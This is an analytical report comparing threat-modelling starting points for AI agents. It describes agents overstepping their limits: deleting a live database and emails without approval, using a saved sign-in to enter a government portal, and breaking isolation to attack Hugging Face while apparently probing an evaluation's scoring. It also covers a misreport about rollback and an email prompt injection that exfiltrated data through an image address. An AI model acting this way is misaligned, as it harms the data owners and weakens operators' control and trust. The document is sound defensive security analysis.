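Nobody can check an agent against a threat catalogue without knowing that the agent exists. Canale and Soulis say that security research on agents generally, including OWASP's lists, presupposes that an organisation knows which agents run where. An attacker profile has the same weakness, since a thief can find the forgotten test copy even if the retailer hasn't listed it. In a system model, managers may be able to pause every agent in the diagram, but not an agent that was left out of it.

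Missing entries, however, do less damage to a catalogue's main claim than to an inventory's. Analysts who check nine of ten agents against a catalogue still have useful results for those nine. Supporters of inventories claim to know the most that could go wrong, and one missing agent can make that claim false.

Starting with losses avoids part of the problem. "The retailer pays money it doesn't owe" is a loss however many agents there are, and analysts who start there would look at the payment service, because every refund has to pass through it. If the payment service capped refunds across the whole company at 50 an hour, with the same $200 limit on each, the most the retailer could lose overnight would be $120,000, whether it had one agent or 20. An asset-centric analysis that began with the retailer's money instead of the agent's permissions could lead to the same control. The retailer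 would need a complete list of the ways to pay a refund, which is much shorter than a list of everything that might request one.

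## What agent incidents show about each starting point

The support agent's losses are invented, but six real incidents from 2025 and 2026 allow a rough test of whether analysts using each starting point would have listed beforehand what later went wrong. In this test, an inventory lists only what the agent's owners had given it access to, even if it could reach more.

### Damage within granted permissions

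In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, which runs events and an online community for software entrepreneurs. SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database's *LLM-Driven Replit Agent Reportedly Executed Unauthorized Destructive Commands During Code Freeze* (2025). Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, reports that the deletion happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

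The agent held credentials for the live database, which its development work shared with the live site. An inventory of what the agent could reach would have shown that it could delete live records and that the only safeguard was written instructions. A model of the system would have shown the shared database. An attacker profile would have shown none of this, because nobody attacked the agent.

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the incident offline in two versions. In one, the software tests used the live database, so an agent that ran them to check a bug fix wiped 1,206 records. In the other, the tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of their sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 sessions with the second. OpenAI's and Anthropic's own coding products deleted nothing in three sessions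 each, because their models asked for permission first. Running the tests on the live database was dangerous, but the product also affected whether records were lost.

The Replit agent told Lemkin that it couldn't undo the deletion. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Analysts who record whether an action is reversible should therefore check the documentation rather than ask the agent.

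The second case occurred in 2026, when the AI assistant OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails belonging to the safety director of Meta's superintelligence division, who had told it only to suggest deletions. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the director said this happened because the agent lost the instruction to wait for approval when it summarised its conversation history.

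OpenClaw had access to the mailbox, so an inventory would have listed "delete email". The inventory would have been less clear if the agent had deleted the emails with a general command shell, because the entry might have read only "run commands". Analysts who started with the system would have asked what information the agent has when it deletes an email, and could have noticed that the approval rule existed only in a conversation that the agent could shorten.

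### Attacks through an agent

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that reads a user's email and company documents to answer questions. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could send an email with hidden instructions, which Copilot might retrieve when the user later asked a question. Copilot would then put confidential data into the address of an image (*EchoLeak*, 2025). The image loaded automatically through an approved Microsoft service, which sent the data outside the company without the user clicking anything.

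Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no attacks on customers that had used it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database listed it at 7.5.

A catalogue of known attacks would have led an analyst to the right question, because prompt injection already headed OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications. So would a profile of an attacker who wants a company's documents and can send it email. An inventory of what the agent could reach would have included the documents, but probably not the route by which they could leave, since few people think of loading an image as a permission to send data.

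The Binance theft in October 2026 was far more costly. The cryptocurrency exchange's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October estimated the impact at about $6.3 billion and did not mention AI. Binance suspected that an attacker had compromised an engineer's laptop, gained access to an internal service and submitted unauthorised withdrawals.

Four days later, Binance described a months-long campaign. EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026) reports that a tampered software download, a fake recruitment process and Binance's internal AI tools helped the attackers reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. A security expert interviewed in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* considered the hijacked AI tool the new element in the theft.

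Binance's co-chief executive, He Yi, said in late November that the company had loosened some permissions during the year's push to adopt AI, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Tightens Employee Access After This Year’s AI Push* (2026). InternetUA's *Binance пов’язала злам на $6,3 млрд із надмірними дозволами для ШІ* (2026) reports that He Yi thought excessive access for AI tools might be linked to the theft, but that the final technical cause was still unknown. It is therefore uncertain how far the AI tool went beyond what Binance meant it to reach.

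A cryptocurrency exchange already knows that thieves want its money, but an attacker profile would lead analysts to ask whom the thieves would approach first. Engineers who work on the wallets are an obvious answer. An up-to-date inventory would have shown the loosened permissions, though not that a fake job interview could be the first step towards using them.

### Agents that went beyond their granted reach

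In June 2026, an OpenAI agent working on a health research task entered Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in September and said that "no personal information is believed to have been accessed at this stage" (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent may also have compromised three other government systems.

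No outsider directed the agent. For a research task, an inventory of granted access might have listed "browse the web", which wouldn't have suggested a break-in at a government portal. In Wang and colleagues' reconstruction, the browser had a saved sign-in for the portal's restricted area. Five models used it in 14 of 15 sessions, and none caused the harm in 30 control sessions. If the real agent had similar access, a more detailed inventory that included saved sign-ins would have revealed it.

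The break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is the clearest example of agents reaching more than they were given access to. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cyber security evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated anyway and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face, the agents reached internal datasets and service credentials.

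A list of each agent's permissions would have shown an isolated workspace. An analyst working from that list might have concluded that the worst possible outcome was something like a faked test result, and would have badly underestimated the harm.

The other starting points had weaknesses too. OWASP's catalogue includes insecure communication between agents, but the evaluation's designers could reasonably have answered that their agents didn't communicate. A system diagram based on the design would have shown the same isolation. Analysts who treated the agents as possible adversaries would have had the best reason to test whether the isolation worked, but they might have guessed the motive wrongly. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, not steal the answers.

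METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. The report is still much more detailed than the public evidence on most incidents.

Wang and colleagues reproduced only the first stage, in which agents that can't finish a task ask other agents for help. In one version, they told the agents not to message each other, but 39 of the 50 agents with an impossible task still did. This result supports OpenAI's advice not to rely on written instructions for containment, although that version also mentioned scoring, which may have encouraged the agents to send messages.

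The two victims, the Australian government and Hugging Face, would have needed a different analysis from OpenAI's because they could not have listed OpenAI's agents in their own inventories. To them, the agent was an outside intruder, so they could sensibly have started with an ordinary analysis of who might break into their systems.

### The incidents against the four starting points

In the table, "yes" means the analysts' first document would have contained the outcome or pointed directly to it. "Partly" means the document would have raised a relevant question that the analysts could easily have answered wrongly. The Medicare and Hugging Face rows are written from OpenAI's point of view.

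| Incident | Attacker? | Inventory of granted access | Threat catalogue | Attacker profile | Losses and system model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | No | Yes: the agent could delete live data | Partly: it might have excessive powers | No | Yes: development work and the live site shared a database |
| EchoLeak, 2025 | Yes, though only in a demonstration | Partly: it showed the data but not the way out | Yes: prompt injection | Yes: an outsider who sends email | Partly: only if the diagram included image loading |
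| Medicare, June 2026 | No | No | Partly: an agent might leave its scope | Partly: only if the agent counted as an adversary | Partly: the loss was easier to name than the route |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | No | No | Partly: agents might communicate | Partly: only if the agents counted as adversaries | Partly: the design showed isolated agents |
| Binance, October 2026 | Yes | Partly: loosened permissions | Partly: a tampered download | Yes: thieves who would target wallet engineers | Partly: it named the loss but perhaps not the AI tool |
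| OpenClaw, 2026 | No | Yes: the agent could delete email | Partly: tool misuse | No | Yes: the approval rule could disappear |

Inventories did best on the two deletions, where the agent misused access it already had, while attacker profiles did best where an outsider wanted to steal something. No incident scored "yes" under both methods, so an organisation that used both would have anticipated four of the six.

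System models also scored "yes" on both deletions, and they gave a better idea of the cause. An analyst who knows only that the agent can delete live data might take away a permission. A system model also shows that development work and the live site share a database, so the analyst could separate the two and leave the agent able to do its job.

Threat catalogues never scored "no", but an entry can fit an incident without helping an analyst much. An entry about agents leaving their scope fits both the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents, yet it gives little idea of where to look. Catalogues scored "yes" only on EchoLeak, where the entry described a specific mechanism.

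No starting point scored "yes" on the Medicare or Hugging Face incident. An inventory of what the agents could actually reach would have done better than a list of the access they had been granted, but OpenAI would have had to test the agents' limits as an attacker would to draw one up. A reliable inventory depends on some attacker-centric work when agents might try to get past their limits.

### How often incidents involve an attacker

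The best starting point for most organisations depends partly on how much real harm comes from attackers, and two collections of incidents differ greatly on this.

Wang and colleagues used AI agents to find and check public reports from January 2025 to October 2026. They kept 199 incidents in which an action that an agent chose caused harm or achieved an attacker's goal. Of the 72 that harmed someone in ordinary use, 62 had no attacker and only two were prompt injections. Of the 89 demonstrations by researchers, 88 involved an adversary and 76 were prompt injections. An organisation that learned about agents mainly from security research would expect very different problems from those that have harmed people.

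The most common causes in the 72 harmful incidents also suggest looking at permissions early. In 23, the agent acted on the wrong thing, such as the wrong database or recipient. In another 21, it took a serious action that no limit or approval step checked. These two causes account for 61% of the incidents. In ten more, the agent went outside its scope, which a list of granted permissions might not cover.

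*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records disclosed from 2022 to early September 2026. A generative AI agent acted in 336 of them, and 81 of those involved real harm.

| Collection | Incidents with real harm | With an attacker | Without an attacker | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 72 | 10 (14%) | 62 (86%) | 0 |
| Kumar and colleagues | 81 | 44 (54%) | 34 (42%) | 3 from research or disclosure |

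Different rules for which incidents to include probably explain much of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues excluded incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner and counted ten attack campaigns from threat reports separately. The registry includes misuse, so it can count cases where a criminal runs an agent against other people. Those cases matter to a government, but they are little help in predicting what the retailer's own support agent might do.

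Wang and colleagues' rules come closer to the retailer's situation, which gives some support to starting with permissions or the system. But neither collection can show how likely the retailer's next incident is to involve an attacker. Kumar and colleagues warn that their counts depend on who publishes, and their largest group of records came from one independent research site.

The share of incidents without an attacker may also be growing. Wang and colleagues counted 13 such incidents in 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while incidents with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Some of that growth could come from more disclosure, especially by AI developers testing their own models.

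### How well catalogues cover incidents

Kumar and colleagues matched their 487 records to OWASP's list for agents. They judged 451 (93%) to be within its scope, and each of those fitted at least one of the ten entries. The other 36 mostly involved robots and other non-generative systems. This is strong evidence against the objection that OWASP's list does not cover harm without an attacker.

This is much weaker evidence that the list would have predicted the incidents. Kumar and colleagues assigned the entries after they knew what had happened, and gave each record 2.14 entries on average. Software rules alone assigned the entries for 175 of the 451 records. Some definitions are also very broad. The registry's definition of "rogue agents" covers harmful behaviour outside an agent's intended function, which could describe a large share of agent failures. Kumar and colleagues work for a company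 that sells agent-security products, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

Other people may choose different entries for the same incident. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, tested OWASP's separate list for language-model applications, a project they help to lead. They classified 46 agent incidents that another OWASP group had already labelled, and reproduced only 26% of the labels. If experts can't agree on which entry fits an incident that has already happened, two analysts may well disagree when they try to identify risks in advance.

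Lambros and Wilson also used three language models to sort 6,639 incidents, mostly software vulnerabilities, under 20 headings. They compared the resulting order with a ranking by about 29 practitioners. Agreement was about 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the data were consistent with no agreement beyond chance. The practitioners ranked by importance, so they weren't necessarily wrong to put a rare but serious risk near the top. But a retailer with time for only three entries shouldn't assume that the practitioners' top three are the most common.

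MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is also incomplete. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) compared it with the AI Incident Database and published research, and listed threats that ATLAS lacked.

Even an analyst who identifies the right category of cause may learn little about a particular agent. Across Wang and colleagues' 108 replications, differences between individual replications explained 75% of the variation in how often agents caused harm, while differences between categories of cause explained 18% and differences between models 2%. The replications are simulations, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. The results still support starting with the details of a deployment, which analysts can get from an inventory or a system model.

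Nobody can use the registry to run an equivalent coverage check on inventories, because what the agent's tools could access is unknown in all 487 records. Of those records, 390 also don't describe how well the controls worked.

### Weaknesses of the test

Hindsight makes inventories look more useful than they are. Anyone who knows that Replit's agent deleted a database will notice "can delete live data" on a list of its permissions. Even a list of 1,000 permissions would count as having covered the incident, although the analysts might never have picked out that entry beforehand. Hindsight also makes system models look better, because it is easy to draw a diagram that includes the part that failed once you know which part it was.

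The accepted cause of an incident can also change. Binance first blamed a compromised laptop, then within four days blamed fake interviews and AI tools. *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened* (Landymore, 2026) blamed employees who let AI write their code. Anyone writing the Binance row on 30 October would have had no reason to include an AI tool. Wang and colleagues had to correct 76 of their 253 records after checking better sources, which contradicted two cases. In one, an AI agent was blamed in a headline for deleting a Swedish television series, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

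Public cases are an unusual sample of all incidents. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes delays even in disclosing a breach of a government system. Less dramatic damage often appears only in technical forums. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found 158 confirmed incidents of agents misusing access to files, mostly from reports on GitHub. That is more than twice Wang and colleagues' total for real harm of every kind, although the two studies covered different periods and used different rules.

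The overlap between databases gives another idea of how much is missing. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in another, with only six in both. If the databases had found their incidents independently, the total would be about

20 × 16 / 6 ≈ 53

and they would have had only 30 of those between them. The real total is probably higher, because incidents that attract a lot of news coverage are likely to reach both.

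Near misses rarely become public. In an example from *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), two coding agents deleted tables from live systems without asking for approval. The tables were temporary and the developers had meant to rebuild them, so the company didn't record a security incident. An inventory of what the agents could reach would have shown the danger, but that advantage doesn't show up in a study of incidents.

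Six incidents are also too few to rank the methods. Inventories scored "yes" on two of the six. The incidents aren't a random sample, but even if they were, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 70%. Another analyst could reasonably change several of the "partly" scores, and two changes would be enough to put a different method ahead.

Better incident reports would allow a fairer test. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), which deals with security incidents, recommends recording what an agent read from and wrote to its memory, how agents delegated tasks and where trust boundaries lay. If reports also listed the permissions the agent had before the incident, other analysts could check whether the harm stayed within those permissions.

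## Experiments that compare starting points

Anyone who scores a method against a past incident already knows what went wrong. Controlled experiments avoid that problem by having people analyse the same system with different methods and then comparing their findings. Researchers have run such experiments on truck software, drones and an airport control tower, but they do not appear to have published one on an AI agent.

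### Ranking assets before looking for threats

Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*, compared STRIDE with a variant called eSTRIDE at a company that makes trucks and buses. A STRIDE team checks every element of its diagram and ranks the threats after finding them. An eSTRIDE team decides what matters before it looks for threats:

1. It draws the diagram, lists the assets and rates how much the confidentiality, integrity and availability of each one matter. It also notes existing protections, such as an encrypted connection.
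2. It follows each asset that has at least one high rating from its source to its destination.
3. Along that path, it considers only threats that could harm a highly rated objective and that existing protections don't already stop.

The teams analysed a system that lets a driver update a truck's software from a phone. If the integrity of that software matters a lot but its confidentiality and availability don't, an eSTRIDE team looks for ways to tamper with the software as it is sent to the truck, and skips the threats of disclosure and denial of service.

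Seven employees took part, and nearly all had security training. Three used STRIDE and four used eSTRIDE. An extended study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2021) added a company that develops and tests self-driving technology, whose eight participants had little security background. Each company had one team per method.

| Result | Truck maker, STRIDE | Truck maker, eSTRIDE | Self-driving company, STRIDE | Self-driving company, eSTRIDE |
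|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority threats | 4 | 8 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium-priority threats | 2 | 1 | 22 | 10 |
| Low-priority threats | 6 | 4 | 12 | 7 |
| All correct threats | 12 | 13 | 40 | 32 |
| Time taken | 3 h 50 min | 5 h 10 min | 7 h | 5 h 45 min |
| High-priority threats per hour | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

Within each company, the two teams found correct threats at about the same rate, but the eSTRIDE team found at least twice as many high-priority ones. The STRIDE teams found more medium- and low-priority threats. STRIDE was faster at the truck maker and slower at the self-driving company.

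The eSTRIDE teams skipped parts of the system but missed few of the high-priority threats that the STRIDE teams found. At the truck maker, the eSTRIDE team found all four. At the self-driving company, the eSTRIDE team found 15 high-priority threats but missed two of the STRIDE team's six, so using both methods would have raised the total to 17.

Beginners also did badly at ranking threats afterwards. At the self-driving company, only 32% of the STRIDE team's priorities matched the researchers', compared with 73% at the truck maker. A retailer without security staff might therefore do better to rate its assets first, since it knows its business better than it knows attacks. But it would never look for threats to an asset it had rated too low.

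Four teams are too few to separate the effect of the method from the effect of the people. The truck maker's STRIDE team documented 15 further threats too vaguely to assess, and some of those could have been high-priority. One entry read "The phone can be hacked", with no explanation of how. Tuma and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the researchers who judged the results had invented eSTRIDE, although industry partners checked the less clear cases.

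The result supports thinking about assets early, but gives weaker support for starting with an inventory of permissions. Both methods begin with a diagram of the system, and eSTRIDE teams mark their assets on it. Shostack recommends a similar approach but would leave the ranking until later.

### Giving analysts a catalogue

*The Role of Catalogues of Threats and Security Controls in Security Risk Assessment* (de Gramatica, Labunets and colleagues, 2015) reported that, in a study of air traffic professionals, non-experts with a catalogue identified threats and controls of the same quality as security experts without one.

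*A new, evidence-based, theory for knowledge reuse in security risk analysis* (Labunets, Massacci and colleagues, 2023) gives a fuller and more cautious account of what appears to be the same experiment. Fifteen professionals analysed an airport control tower whose staff work from another site. Independent industry experts scored the results from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent).

| Group | People | Average score for threats | Average score for controls |
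|---|---|---|---|
| Security experts with a catalogue | 4 | 4.12 | 3.75 |
| Security experts without a catalogue | 5 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Aviation professionals without security knowledge, with a catalogue | 6 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The non-experts scored slightly lower than the experts who had no catalogue. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but a separate test didn't show that the groups were equal to within 0.7 points either, and the groups were too small to settle the question. The benefit to security experts was clearer, with a statistically significant gain of 1.32 points for threats, though that comparison included only nine people.

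Catalogue size seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Which Security Catalogue Is Better for Novices?*, Labunets, Paci and Massacci (2015) gave 18 master's students either an aviation catalogue, with 32 threats in 155 pages, or a general one, with 621 threats in about 2,500 pages. The students found the aviation catalogue more useful, but the quality of their work didn't differ significantly. They worked in nine pairs, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected. One professional in the other experiment watched colleagues get lost in the general catalogue and keep returning to "the same two or three items".

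These experiments provide little evidence on whether a catalogue should come first, because the researchers gave every participant a finished asset analysis to start from and tested a catalogue as an addition to it. Labunets and colleagues also interviewed 20 air traffic specialists in groups. Senior specialists preferred to brainstorm first and then check a catalogue for anything they had forgotten, whereas the researchers expected novices to use one to find threats. The retailer's staff are closer to the novices, so they have more reason than a security consultant to open OWASP's list early.

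### Starting with imagined attackers

The Software Engineering Institute ran a much larger comparison with more than 250 people, from students to professionals. *Adventures in Threat Modeling* (Mead, 2018) describes how teams applied different methods to an aircraft maintenance app and a drone. Some used STRIDE. Others used Security Cards, a deck that prompts people to brainstorm about attackers' motives, resources and methods, and about whom an attack would affect. The third and most attacker-centric method was Persona non Grata, in which people invent a specific attacker, such as a contractor with a grudge, and work out what that person would do.

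Teams using Persona non Grata covered the narrowest range of threats but agreed with one another most. Security Cards produced the widest range, with large differences between teams, and STRIDE results also varied a lot. No method led teams to report most of the valid threats.

Agreement between teams is useful to a retailer that can afford only one team, because the result depends less on who is in it. But teams can also agree because they overlook the same things, and Mead reports that teams using some methods never found certain types of threat. The institute then combined the three methods into a hybrid that starts with the system's business goal, assets and security goals, and then considers attackers.

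*Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024) summarises two experiments that compared attack trees with misuse cases, which describe how someone might abuse a system. People found more threats with attack trees, although in one experiment the difference wasn't statistically significant. Since both techniques describe an attacker's actions, neither experiment tested whether a risk analysis should start with the attacker.

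The results of small experiments like this don't always replicate. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes one in which people identified threats more effectively with a visual method than with a textual one. When researchers repeated it, they found the two methods equivalent. The advantage of eSTRIDE could also disappear if its experiment were repeated.

### Comparisons on AI systems

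*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing starting points for agents. The researchers applied three methods to a small company's system, in which language-model agents read customers' emails and produce market reports. One method groups threats by asset, such as data or models. Another, ADMIn, starts with types of attack. The third, ThreatFinderAI, combines a diagram of assets with attack graphs.

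Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues checked the three methods' results against OWASP's ten risks for language-model applications, nine of which were relevant. All three covered data leaks, poisoned data and excessive use of computing resources. ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI also covered prompt injection, which the asset-grouping method missed. None covered the other five relevant risks, which included supply-chain weaknesses and excessive agency (a model having too much power to act).

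The age of each method's threat list probably explains more of this than where the method starts. The asset-grouping method relies on STRIDE and older attacks on machine learning. ThreatFinderAI also starts from assets, but it draws on MITRE ATLAS and an OWASP knowledge base, and it found prompt injection. The gap on excessive agency is more informative, because listing what an agent may do is the obvious way to notice that it can do too much. But these methods treat data, models and prompts as the assets and don't list permissions, so the study didn't test the kind of inventory that OpenAI recommends.

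The study is also limited because the researchers applied all three methods themselves, to a single system, and used a threat catalogue as the yardstick, which favours methods built on similar catalogues. Seven of the company's developers rated ThreatFinderAI highest, but they had read a report on the methods rather than used them. ThreatFinderAI's creators had tested it earlier in *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024), where participants used it to recreate experts' threat model of a healthcare platform. That test shows that people can use the method, but not that they would do better with it than with another.

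Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, compared two threat-centric methods on Google's protocol for agents that shop and pay on people's behalf. They used MAESTRO to compile 48 threats, then checked how many an automated STRIDE tool would find. The tool fully or partly covered 32 of them (67%), with a language model judging the matches. Because the list came from MAESTRO, the tool could at best equal MAESTRO's score, so the result is better evidence that the methods differ than that MAESTRO is superior.

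### Language models as analysts

If language models could analyse threats reliably, the choice of starting point would matter less, because the retailer could run all four analyses in an afternoon. Developers are already building tools for this. *ThreatForest* (2026) uses agents to generate attack trees and match the steps to a catalogue of techniques. In *ASTRIDE* (2025), Bandara, Hass and colleagues add a category for attacks on agents to STRIDE and train models to find threats in system diagrams. In one example, a model found only prompt injection before training and three threats afterwards. However, they trained the models on about 1,200 synthetic records and didn't compare the results with those of human analysts.

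Tests of accuracy have been less encouraging. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models*, Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy (2026) had eight models classify threats to 5G networks under STRIDE, in 52 configurations. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently or by enough to be reliable. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with human experts and found that the models rated risks 1.66 points lower on average. The experts weren't necessarily right, but a retailer that used such a model to decide which threats to ignore would ignore more than if it used the experts' ratings. The five models, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

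People would still have to review the output. If each of the four analyses produced 50 threats and each threat took five minutes to check, the retailer would need almost 17 hours. It would have to choose which analysis to read first and might not get to the last one.

### What carries over to agents

Some of these findings are more about the analysts than the systems they studied. Analysts run short of time, describe threats vaguely and misjudge priorities whether they are studying a truck or an AI agent, so deciding early what matters probably also helps when the system is an agent.

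The shortcuts in eSTRIDE are riskier. Suppose the retailer rates its customer records high for confidentiality and low for integrity and availability. An eSTRIDE team would follow the records from the database through the agent to outgoing email, but would skip tampering because it harms integrity. Analysts who classify prompt injection as tampering would then miss one of the most likely ways for the records to leak. Text that alters an agent's input can also change where the agent sends data, so the retailer can't safely separate integrity from confidentiality.

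An agent's unpredictable behaviour also makes it harder to dismiss a threat as infeasible. The truck maker's eSTRIDE team rejected as infeasible three threats that the researchers counted as correct, even though a truck's software is far more predictable than an agent. Tuma and colleagues found that arguments about feasibility could stall a team. Analysts could often settle such an argument sooner by trying the attack 100 times on a test copy of the agent.

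Existing protections need the same treatment. An eSTRIDE team at OpenAI might have recorded its agents' isolation as a protection and then skipped the threats that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

### A better experiment

A more decisive experiment would measure how much harm each starting point prevents, since a long list of threats prevents little harm if nobody acts on the right ones. Researchers could build three agents in a sealed test environment, for example one for customer support, one for programming and one for paying invoices. Each would have fictional data and some realistic faults, such as a forgotten token or a database field that updates too early.

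Researchers would randomly assign teams to begin with an inventory, a threat catalogue, an attacker profile or a system model. A fifth group could begin however it liked. Every team would get the same documents and one working day. Teams would spend the first two hours on their assigned starting point and could then use any method, because the dispute is about what comes first. Finally, each team would choose controls within a fixed budget.

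The researchers would then install each team's controls and run the agents thousands of times, with ordinary requests, ambiguous instructions, tool failures and skilled attackers. Each team's score would be

losses prevented − cost of legitimate work blocked

so a team couldn't win by switching the agent off. Repeated runs would average out the agents' unpredictability, and the score wouldn't depend on any method's own list of threats.

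The number of teams needed for each starting point depends on d, the difference between two methods divided by the typical spread between teams. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, it is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Detecting a large difference (d = 0.8) would take 25 teams of three in each of five groups, or 375 people. Detecting a medium one (d = 0.5) would take 63 teams per group, or 945 people. Comparing every pair of methods would take more. The Software Engineering Institute ran a study with more than 250 participants, so the 375-person version is feasible, though expensive. Researchers could first run a cheap pilot with language models in place of the teams, but the result might not hold for people.

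Which starting point scores better could still depend on the mix of tests, so the researchers should publish separate scores for attacks, mistakes and tool failures. A retailer could then weight those scores to match its own agent.

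## From what an agent can reach to an estimate of risk

If the retailer's inventory is complete, the support agent can lose at most $120,000 in refunds overnight. The retailer can't work out from the inventory how soon, if ever, to expect such a night. An inventory gives an upper limit for one of the three terms in the simple risk formula, the size of the harm. It also helps in estimating the chance that harm follows once an event has started, because it records which controls the payment service and the database enforce. It gives only hints about the chance that an event starts, such as the fact that strangers can write to the mailbox.

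### Expected loss

An analyst with figures for all three terms can combine them across events. If each event happens at most once a year,

expected loss per year = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + …

where p is the yearly probability that an event causes harm and L is the loss if it does. Suppose the retailer also runs a deployment agent, which releases new versions of its website. A bad release in the busiest week of the year could cost $2 million in sales. The probabilities below are invented.

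| Agent | Largest loss | Yearly probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent (refunds) | $120,000 | 5% | $6,000 |
| Deployment agent | $2,000,000 | 0.1% | $2,000 |

An analyst who ranks agents by reach would secure the deployment agent first, because it could lose almost 17 times as much. Ranking them by expected loss would reverse the order, because the support agent's expected loss is three times higher.

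The table assumes that each event causes either the maximum loss or none, but most bad nights would cost less than the maximum, for instance because the agent ran out of orders to refund. If the average bad night cost $20,000, the support agent's expected loss would be only $1,000. Multiplying the inventory's maximum by the chance of any loss therefore gives an upper bound on the expected loss from that event.

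The sum also has to include smaller events. The fraudster who plants false claims in the agent's tickets could take $10,400 a year, far less than the $120,000. If the chance of that loss is 40%, it adds $4,160 to the expected loss.

### When the probability is a guess

Nobody at the retailer could know that the chance of a disastrous release is 0.1% a year. If an agent runs for n years without a disaster, the yearly probability could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a disaster. The retailer could instead pool a year of records with 3,000 other companies, but only if their agents and controls were much like its own.

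Suppose the retailer can say only that the probability lies between 0.01% and 1%. The deployment agent's expected loss is then between $200 and $20,000. It exceeds the support agent's $6,000 once the probability is above 0.3%, well inside the range, so the retailer can't say which agent should come first.

Using the middle guess doesn't solve this. If 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally plausible, their average is 0.37%, and the expected loss is $7,400 rather than the $2,000 implied by the middle guess. The 1% guess contributes about 90% of that $7,400.

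Limiting the loss helps more than halving its probability. If the retailer had its hosting service show each new version to 5% of visitors first, and the harm from a bad release was proportional to the number of visitors who saw it, the retailer could lose at most $100,000. The expected loss would then be between $10 and $1,000, so even the top of the range would be below the support agent's $6,000. Halving the probability instead would leave a range of $100 to $10,000, which includes $6,000, so the ranking would still be uncertain.

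In general the range has a width of

L × (highest p − lowest p)

so cutting the largest loss by 95% also removes 95% of the uncertainty in dollars. Cutting every probability by 95% would do the same on paper. But the retailer can test a limit in an afternoon by trying to exceed it, whereas it would struggle to prove that a rare event had become 20 times rarer.

Expected loss also doesn't account for how large a loss the retailer can survive. A company with $1 million in reserves might readily accept an expected loss of $2,000 a year, but a single loss of $2 million would bankrupt it.

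### What an approval limit does

Suppose the payment service requires a manager's approval for any refund that would take the night's total above $1,000. The agent can issue five refunds at the $200 maximum before it has to wait for approval. The most it can wrongly pay out without approval falls from $120,000 to $1,000, whether the cause is a thief, a repeated request or a misread instruction. At a probability of 5%, the expected loss falls from $6,000 to $50. Even if such a night were certain to happen once a year, the loss would be $1,000, a sixth of the expected loss without the limit.

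The wording of the rule matters because if approval starts only after the total has reached $1,000, an agent that has paid out $999 can still issue another $200 without approval.

The limit is also only as good as the person who approves the next refund. Imagine that a tired manager has a 10% chance of waving everything through, which releases the full $120,000. The expected loss is then

5% × (90% × $1,000 + 10% × $120,000) = $645

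or about 13 times the figure with a careful manager. OpenAI advises organisations to show reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. It accepts that a second AI model can flag doubtful cases, but says such checks should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically.

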